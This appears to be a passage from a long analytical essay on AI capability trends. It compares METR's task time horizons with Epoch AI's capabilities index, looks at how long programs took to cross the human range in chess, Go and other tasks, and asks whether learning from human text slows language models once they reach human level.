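METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For many of the longest tasks it has to estimate instead, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

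P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

This is the ECI's formula with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty, so Lewis regards the two graphs as showing the same thing. Epoch AI plots capability itself, whereas METR's headline figure is its exponential, h. Lewis finds that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points scored on METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly suggests that the horizon may add little to the plain score, and notes that only 14 of METR's tasks were one to four hours long, the range that leading models were passing through in 2025.

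The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons for both kinds of work double every four months, their lines on a logarithmic plot stay a constant distance apart, and the screen-based tasks lag by about two years.

### The same models on both measures

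The table gives three OpenAI models on both scales, with METR's horizons as published in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |

Between GPT-4 and o3, the index rose by 21.3 points and the horizon became 35 times as long. Between o3 and GPT-5, the index rose by another 2.9 points and the horizon became 1.8 times as long. The index gained about 0.8 points a month in both periods, while the horizon's growth sped up from about 5 minutes a month to about 25. Most of that acceleration disappears if we count doublings instead of minutes, because the horizon doubled about every five months before o3 and slightly faster afterwards.

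The comparison over two years is fairly reliable, but the one over four months isn't. Epoch AI gave o3 a score of about 144 in an early edition of its table, and with that score the index's pace would have doubled. METR's 95% intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) overlap. On METR's previous set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was only 138 minutes.

In March 2026, METR revised its figures again to correct a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake had made the curves too shallow, which inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 320 to 293 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is probably somewhat below 214 minutes as well, but a cut of that size makes little difference to a sixtyfold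 rise since GPT-4.

It is harder to settle which scale is the better guide to ability. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from 293 to 719 minutes) would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI combined. Lewis thinks this is absurd and suggests that the exponential trend comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. On this account, the time a person needs grows exponentially as problems get harder for them, from seconds for a multiplication to weeks for a graduate exam question, so steady gains in ability would appear as a horizon that keeps doubling.

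Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) is more favorable to METR's measure. She warns against reading speed-ups or slopes into most benchmark scores, because the designer's choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. But she considers the time horizon an exception, since an hour of work is a real quantity. Both views can be right for different purposes. An employer who pays by the hour may care about the linear plot, while someone comparing the skill of successive models has better reason to use the logarithmic one.

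### From one-hour tasks to one-month tasks

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. At one doubling every four months, that takes about two and a half years.

| Months since the one-hour mark | Horizon | Distance covered, linear plot | Distance covered, logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0% | 0% |
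| 12 | 8 hours | 4% | 41% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 38% | 81% |
| 25.5 | 84 hours | 50% | 86% |
| 29.5 | 167 hours | 100% | 100% |

The models improve in the same way throughout, but on the linear plot they cover half the distance in the last four months. A manager who looked at that plot after a year would see almost no movement and could easily conclude that one-month projects were decades away. On the logarithmic plot, the same manager would see that the models had covered two-fifths of the distance.

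Ethan Mollick, a business professor, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that organisations that made their AI plans before the winter of 2025 planned for systems that could do a couple of hours of work. A few months later, they had systems that could do sixteen hours or more. Exponential growth adds more in each equal period than in the one before, so people experience steady doubling as a series of shocks.

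The figure of two and a half years depends directly on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and at that rate the same passage would take 1.8 years. Its estimate for the period since 2019 was 196 days, and at that rate the passage would take four years.

### Human level may not be on the scale

Human level may have no finite value on this scale, and a horizon of one month is not the same as human level. METR defines a task's length as the time people took to complete it. Someone who can run a one-month project can usually run a two-month one by working for longer, so there is no obvious length at which capable people stop succeeding. An AI system that matched them on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

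The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects growth faster than exponential. One reason is that an exponential curve eventually passes any finite task length but never reaches infinity. If AI does match people at tasks of every length on some date, the doublings must come faster and faster before then.

Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If each doubling takes a twentieth less time, they fit into 80 months, and if it takes a fiftieth less, into 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A forecaster could barely tell these cases apart at first, because a horizon starting at one hour would grow to one month in about 22, 25 and 28 months respectively.

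In a post on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR calls the underlying argument good but objects to forecasts that rely on it. In the AI Futures model, changing how quickly the doubling time shrinks can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set this rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

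The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* also rose too early. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* noted that the curve predicted four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only about 70 minutes. This is evidence against that particular curve, but not against one that bends upward later.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas people who work on something for months usually do so with colleagues and a manager. These tasks therefore can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the usual supervision.

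The premise that people have no finite horizon is also questionable. According to Lewis, METR's human testers would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half if METR scored them as it scores models. METR replies that the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so this figure surely understates their ability. But people fail at some work however long they have. Lewis asks what time horizon an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If "human level" means an infinite horizon, it describes something like humanity's ability to finish whatever it has finished, and no specified group of people has that ability.

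The infinite horizon is a property of METR's scale, and other scales avoid it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, at finite points on a scale modelled on the ECI. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles that are hard for models, and near chance on science questions that are easy for models, so no single axis can rank both people and models, and the post goes on to use four. A finite position is always possible in principle, because replacing the horizon h with h/(1 + h) moves infinity to 1 and keeps every model in order. The forecast that matters is the date on which AI matches a stated group of people, and it has to rest on something other than the infinite horizon.

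### Success half the time

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, and some commentators took this to mean that AI had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied that the alarm was based on a low bar of 50% success. He argues that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a test that requires success only half the time does not address. He notes that the horizon at 80% success is still well within the range METR's tasks can measure.

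The figures support him on the size of the gap. Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which led METR's list in March 2026, the 80% horizon was 70 minutes and the 50% horizon was 12 hours, about a tenfold gap.

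But the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, so requiring 80% reliability mostly delays the trend. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or nine months at one doubling every four months. If it is ten times shorter, the delay is a little over a year. Progress on one-month tasks also looks more gradual when measured by success rate. If success rates continued to fall as gradually with task length as they do for Opus 4.6, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete about 5% of one-month tasks. The share would rise to 14% after a year, 36% after two and 50% after two and a half, then take another 13 months to reach 80%.

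The tenfold gap may be partly an artefact of the curve METR fits. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's analysis, changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Using other reasonable curves has similar effects on recent models, lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raising the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

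Marcus also objects to extending the line. A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doing so until it leaves for college, and he calls the assumption that it will the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A logarithmic plot makes this mistake easy, because exponential growth that must eventually end looks like a straight line that could go on forever. But going from 12 hours to one month takes fewer than four doublings, and the fact that growth must end eventually is no particular reason to expect it to stop within them. Marcus does suggest several possible causes of a slowdown, including shortages of energy and chips, and the difficulty of extending methods that work for code and mathematics to areas where a computer can't check the answer.

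His demand for figures at 95% or 99% success is harder to meet. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. It expects the trend at such levels to resemble the others but has not been able to check. There is not yet a measured trend to plot, on any scale, for work that is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

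## How wide the range of human ability is

Bostrom's remark about the train relies on a picture of intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had been showing to audiences for years. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long line and puts the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, a little beyond a mouse and a chimpanzee. He leaves most of the line for minds greater than Einstein's. In everyday life, the village idiot and Einstein seem to be at opposite ends of the scale.

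Chess programs took about half a century to get from a beginner's level to the world champion's. This is evidence against the view that the range of human ability is so narrow that steadily improving AI should cross it quickly.

### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are probably minor adjustments. The gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. But mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so shared parts alone don't show that two minds are close in ability. The argument also depends on how much the brains differ in size and wiring.

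Evolutionary timescales seem to support the same view. The lineages of mice and humans split roughly 90 million years ago, and those of chimpanzees and humans six or seven million years ago, while modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years. If evolution took millions of years to get from an ape to the village idiot and very little time to get from there to Einstein, engineers might also find the last step short.

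Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about how much room there may be above Einstein, and it gives no timetable for AI. Other writers spelled out what his picture would mean for the speed of AI progress. Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, notes that if AI had to progress slowly from village idiot to Einstein, people would have ample time to see powerful AI coming, whereas on Yudkowsky's scale it would probably pass through that range quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme illustration in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), in which AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

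When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. They may have been thinking of different quantities. Einstein made exceptional contributions to physics with a brain much like anyone else's, and neither fact determines how far apart the points should be. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much effort it takes to build a machine that performs as well. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on that effort and on how fast developers can supply it.

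### Good designs and faulty copies

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains is a poor guide to how much work it takes to raise an AI from low to high human ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, some of which reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. Repairing a slow one might take an afternoon, because it has nearly all the engineering of a fast one and only its fuel tank is broken. Someone who has just built a first car from scratch and got it to crawl may need two centuries of work to reach the same speed. Likewise, a person's low ability may come from damage to a very good design, whereas an AI at the same level may be working as built and limited by the design itself.

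Grace suggests that the damage comes largely from harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people always carry some. Intelligence would then vary from person to person whether it was easy or hard to improve by design.

This is a good reply to the argument from similar brains, though it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. It also applies less well to language models than to most other machines. A reader suggested to Grace that computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already had. She answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, so it would be strange if a field with a good design had only broken copies of it. But GPT-3 was something like a broken copy of a good design. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was less than half its size, beat it on most tests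 after training on more than four times as much text. Developers can also improve a working model by enlarging it, which nobody can do with a brain.

AI Impacts also looked for direct evidence that human performance varies widely. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But such ratios depend on the measure, and adding some easy questions to the Putnam would shrink them without any change in the students. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on many physical and mental measures, and found that the best usually did only two or three times as well as the worst.

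### How long earlier programs took

Dates are better evidence because the choice of scale does not affect them. AI Impacts looked up when programs first matched human beginners at several tasks and when they surpassed the best humans. The table shows its results, along with one for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which uses a similar method.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
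|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the best player, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | about 20 |
| Limit Texas hold'em | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

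These figures are rough. For StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) counts only up to high professional level, so its figure doesn't cover the whole human range. For draughts, Grace counts from 1956 because Arthur Samuel showed his program on television that year. She warns in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) that the data are somewhat unreliable.

The end date for draughts depends on one man, Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game for decades. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996), in *CHINOOK*, describe a 1990 exhibition match in which he beat their program, Chinook, by one win to none, with 13 draws. Nobody had come closer to beating him in a match for over 40 years. So Chinook may already have been better than everyone else in 1990, and may have spent four more years catching up with him.

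In Go, older methods took decades to cover all but the top of the human range, which a new method then covered in months. Early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, can say only that they had passed beginners by 1987. According to Alexander, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

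#### Two tasks of recognition

ImageNet is the only quick crossing in the table, and its human baselines come from very few people. In this test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried it without training and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The trained baseline is 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. A Microsoft network passed it in 2015.

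The crossing takes four years if we start instead from the weakest of the five people, whose score the 2011 contest winner roughly matched. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same trained person's score as average and defines superhuman as making half as many errors as that person, a level programs reached in 2017. Nobody knows how well a very gifted and practised person would do, so the full human range may be wider than any of these estimates.

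AI Impacts also studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect in photographs of the retina. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) sets the expert level at the average of 14 ophthalmologists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88% and cleared 84%, and one from Google in 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but these two programs are twenty years apart.

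Twenty years is a long time for the last small step, and it doesn't include the time programs would have needed to get from a layman's level to an expert's. A good result in one test also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison, published in 2021, of seven systems on 311,604 images from American veterans. The systems caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

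### Chess below and above the best human

Chess has the best records, and they make it possible to check whether progress slowed at human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a machine at an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, while the highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. The average yearly gains are

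below the best human: (2902 − 800) / (2006 − 1957) = 2102 / 49 ≈ 43 points

above the best human: (3558 − 2902) / (2020 − 2006) = 656 / 14 ≈ 47 points

(A summary at the top of AI Impacts' page gives 11 years for the later period, but its text gives 14, which matches the dates.)

The slope of chess programs' ratings hardly changes at human level, as the third step of the inference predicts. At 43 points a year, a program would have taken about 16 years to get from beginner to average player (1500), another 16 to reach professional level (2200) and 16 more to pass the best human. The passage was still slow because the range from beginner to best human was about 2,100 points wide.

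The starting figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. If the true rating in 1957 was 400 points higher, the average gain below human level was 35 points a year. If it was 400 points lower, the average gain was 51 points a year. Neither rate implies a large break in the trend in 2006. But an average between two dates can't show whether progress was steady between them.

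The ratings also come from different pools of players, and an Elo rating compares a player only with others in the same pool, directly or through shared opponents. The human ratings come from games between people, while the machine ratings for 2006 and 2020 come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which mostly plays programs against each other. If the Swedish ratings are 100 points too high by human standards, programs passed the best human around 2008 rather than 2006, but the slope after 2006 stays the same. If games between programs exaggerate differences in strength, the slope after 2006 is too steep, and progress could have slowed moderately without the ratings showing it.

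Differences between rating pools also help explain why AI Impacts doesn't end the crossing in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Winning one match does not prove a higher rating, and Deep Blue ran on specially built hardware, whereas programs on the Swedish list are tested on ordinary computers. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

Progress seems to have slowed after 2020. Shah and colleagues' figure of 3643 for 2024, if it comes from the same list, implies a gain of only about 21 points a year since then. Programs were already more than 600 points above the best human by 2020, so reaching human level is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. Near-perfect players draw most of their games, which makes further rating gains harder.

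### Why the crossings were so slow

Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's data. He then collected several explanations for the conflict and found fault with nearly all of them.

#### Harmful mutations

Alexander doubts that Grace's account of mutations is enough. It explains why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. The account also doesn't explain why programs needed decades to cross the smaller gap.

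*Scaling laws vs individual differences* extends the idea by comparing brains with language models. Brain size varies by less than a factor of two between people, and doubling a model's size lowers its loss only a little, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. One possible explanation is that near human level, a small drop in loss makes many more tasks possible. Another is that mutations make signals in the brain noisier, which would barely affect recognising an object at a glance but could ruin a long chain of reasoning.

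The range of human ability could be narrow in reliability per step and wide in results, because small differences in reliability compound over tasks with many steps.

#### Brains not built for the task

A powerful brain can be very bad at tasks it did not evolve for, such as mental arithmetic. People do rapid calculations without noticing when they catch a ball, yet most can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose expensive gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. In chess, bad players may be close to the worst possible play, while masters have found a way to apply much more of their brain's power to the game.

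Yudkowsky similarly describes humans as adapted to hunting and arguing over meat rather than to science. He uses this to show how far Einstein fell short of what is possible, but it is also a reason to expect human scientific ability to vary widely.

This explanation predicts a narrow range for tasks that brains did evolve for, such as seeing, and the three years for ImageNet fit that. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which also relies on seeing and moving. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Waymo has since reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on the same roads, but that took several more years and compares its cars with average drivers. The twenty years for retinopathy don't fit the explanation well either.

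#### Uneven sub-skills

A self-driving car may have better reflexes than any person and still handle ice on the road badly. Its overall performance then falls within the human range even if none of its separate skills does. Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average lands within the human range so often. A commenter on his post plausibly suggests that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

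AI can pass through human level at a job slowly even when the human range is narrow on each skill the job needs. Suppose a job needs two skills, and AI takes one year to cross the human range on each. If it crosses on one in 2020 and on the other in 2030, then in between it is better than any person at the first skill and worse than any person at the second. An employer would see a system that stayed near human level at the job for about a decade.

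Language models have uneven skills too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing all minds on a single line from less to more intelligent, and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He had been imagining the point when AI has all the relevant abilities, and had thought too little about the period when it has only some.

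#### A range that really is wide

Alexander's last explanation is that Hofstadter was right. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach 20 and continues at the same rate of four points a year, it needs another seven and a half years to reach the village idiot and then more than 37 years to get from there to Einstein.

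He cites brain size as support. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is between 275 and 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains is almost as big as the gap between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. But brain size is only loosely related to intelligence, and the comparison depends on using differences instead of ratios. The largest human brain in the sample was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which was more than twice the size of a large chimpanzee's.

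This explanation fits every slow crossing, partly because it adds little to the observation that the crossings were slow. "Wide" has a definite meaning only when the range is measured in some unit, such as years or tenfold increases in computation. Of Alexander's explanations, uneven sub-skills fit the slow cases best, because they apply to driving and medical images as well as to board games. They are also the most likely to apply to language models.

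### Whether language models will be as slow

Most of the slow crossings of the human range come from board games, and for most of that time people wrote the programs by hand. AI Impacts warns that other tasks may differ, and that past crossing times are a weaker guide if future progress is substantially different. Language models do improve differently, since they learn from data and their developers increase the inputs far faster.

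A commenter on Alexander's post points out that early chess programs mostly searched through possible moves and replies. Each further move multiplies the number of positions to check, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in how far ahead a program could look. If computing power doubled every two years between 1957 and 2006, it grew by a little over seven factors of ten. Grace estimated in 2013 that in six fields, including chess and Go, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. On that estimate, crossing the human range in chess took 11 to 15 tenfold increases in effective compute.

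Effective compute for language models may now be growing about fifteenfold a year, fivefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. That is 1.18 tenfold increases a year (log₁₀ 15). At this pace, the increases that took 49 years in chess would take 9 to 13. This conversion is rough, because computation for playing a game is not the same as computation for training a model. But it suggests that much of the slowness in chess came from slow growth in the inputs.

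### Standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to measure the range of human ability in terms of language models' effective compute. He estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. He calls the post speculative and says the figure has "huge error bars".

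The standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. If a skill follows a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84% of the group. In Greenblatt's example of a profession with 2 million members, a person three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, a person four above ranks 63rd, and five above is just beyond the best member. Six standard deviations therefore cover the range from a member one below the median, who does better than only 16% of colleagues, to the best member.

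Some of the evidence comes from exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt summarizes this as a gain of about one standard deviation for 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. He also compared o1-preview, o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason before they answer. Each was about one standard deviation better than the one before at competitive programming and at a mathematics contest, and each probably used about ten times as much effective compute in reinforcement learning. All these tests have clear right answers, so the same increase in compute could well bring a smaller gain in work such as managing people.

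If a model gains *s* standard deviations per tenfold increase and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

years to cross six standard deviations = 6 / (*s* × log₁₀ *g*)

The table gives the results for fifteenfold, tenfold and sixfold growth. Tenfold is Genewein and colleagues' estimate. Sixfold growth would follow if computation only doubled each year while algorithms kept contributing a factor of three.

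| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Fifteenfold growth | Tenfold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 years | 6.0 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.2 | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| 4 | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 | 0.9 years | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |

At about the current rate, models would take four to eight years to cross the range, which is much faster than in chess but hardly sudden. At five standard deviations per tenfold increase, they would take about a year. Greenblatt has written elsewhere that he can easily imagine the rate rising to between four and six by the time AI reaches human level, though he thinks such a fast passage is unlikely. He expects it would then take months or perhaps weeks rather than days. That is shorter than the times in the table and would also require effective compute to grow faster,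 as it might if AI systems were doing much of the research.

#### Where the higher rates come from

The figure of six standard deviations comes from the relation between brain size and IQ in humans. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A brain ten times larger than average would be about 20 standard deviations above average in size, since 1.12^20 ≈ 10, and if the relation held, it would be 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations above average in IQ. But training a language model ten times larger, with training text to match, takes a hundred times the computation, so by this comparison a tenfold increase in computation yields only three standard deviations.

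This is a very long extrapolation from a weak correlation. Using neuron counts instead of brain size doesn't make it much more reliable. In *How wide is human level intelligence*, tickybob cites standard deviations of 10% to 17% for neurons in the cortex, depending on the study. With those figures, the same calculation gives between 4.4 and 7.2 standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt adds that aging and harmful mutations may shrink brains and also make them work less well, in which case size explains less than the correlation suggests.

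AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without human games, shows that a high rate is possible for a machine. Between the 15th and the 40th hour of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt puts this gain at 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation, or about four per tenfold increase. But he notes that successive Go programs moved through the human range more slowly, and that a single training run can make progress look faster than it is.

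Chess programs improved much more slowly with compute. If the range from beginner to world champion in chess is also about six standard deviations, they gained about half a standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The rate evidently depends on the method and the task, so a forecaster can't assume that a rate measured in one case applies to all others.

Progress may also slow near the top of the range. Judging by past crossings, Greenblatt thinks his estimate probably overstates how fast models will improve among the best humans. His alternative is that each tenfold increase improves a model's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. With fifteenfold growth a year, a model in a profession of 2 million would then take about two years to move from 1,000th place to first, compared with a little over one year if each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations.

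Growth in computation may not last through the passage either. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before manufacturers need new factories. After growth in computation slows, AI progress might take another two or three years to slow. A one-year passage could be over by then, but a five-year passage might not be.

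## Whether learning from human data slows models at human level

All of these crossing times depend on models continuing to improve at about the same rate once they are as good as human professionals. Chess programs did, but they mostly searched through possible moves and relied little on copying human games. A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, so its progress might slow once it has learned most of what those people knew.

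### The case for a slowdown

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, argued in 2023 that it is a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond the best human performance. In his view, GPT-3 can write a poem or explain some physics because it reproduces the kind of thing people write. The gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore came from approximating human writing more closely, and a perfect approximation would simply be human writing. He expects progress to continue after this method runs out, but developers will have to rely on other methods, which will probably be slower. The change would appear as a kink on a plot of capability against inputs.

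On this view, the limit comes from the data. The same kind of network, trained on weather station readings, would get better at predicting them regardless of how well people forecast the weather.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng noticed a similar slowdown in supervised learning, an older kind of AI in which people label examples (this photograph shows a cat) and a program learns to give the same labels. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) explains why progress is faster while people are still better than the program. They can supply labels more accurate than its output, and they can look at its mistakes and work out what it missed. Their error rate also shows how much improvement is possible. If a program gets 10% of examples wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, at least eight of those ten percentage points are avoidable. Once people can no longer find examples that the program gets wrong,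 all three aids are gone, and Ng says that progress is usually slower from then on.

Ng uses a demanding definition of "human level". In his example of diagnosing X-rays, an untrained person has an error rate of 15%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use the team's 2%, since a team can label the images. He allows an exception when a speech recogniser beats people on average but is still worse than them at fast speech, because its developers can go on using human help for those recordings.

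*Why human-level performance?*, a set of notes on Ng's lectures, describes accuracy rising quickly towards human level and then more slowly. Part of that slowdown may come from the measure itself, since percentage scores flatten near 100%.

Ng's argument applies only partly to language models. When a model learns to predict text, the right answer is always the next token, so nobody has to supply a better one. But developers then train the model on answers that people wrote or rated, and there they face the difficulty he describes.

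### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The usual reply is that a model which predicts human text is not limited to the ability of the people who wrote it. In full, it runs:

1. Training rewards any change that lowers the loss.
2. The lowest possible loss, the constant *e* in the scaling law, depends on how predictable the text is. The skill of its authors doesn't enter into it.
3. A person who tried to predict the same text would do much worse than that minimum.
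4. So training still rewards improvement after a model predicts text as well as a person does.
5. Some of that improvement would require abilities that the authors lacked.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. Predicting a writer's mistakes also takes knowledge about the writer that the writer doesn't need in order to make them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, makes the same argument.

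The reply refutes the claim that human text sets a hard ceiling, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what models will learn. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers, and a commenter on his post objects that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to what a particular system will reach. A model can also lower its loss by learning minor details, such as which authors misspell "separate", and it may make many thousands of such improvements before it makes one that would help a scientist.

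A model's writing can also be worse than the model is capable of. A model that could spot every error in a weak student's essay would still make the same kinds of error if asked to continue the essay, because that is the most likely continuation. Developers need some further step to get the better answer from the model.

### People against models at guessing the next word

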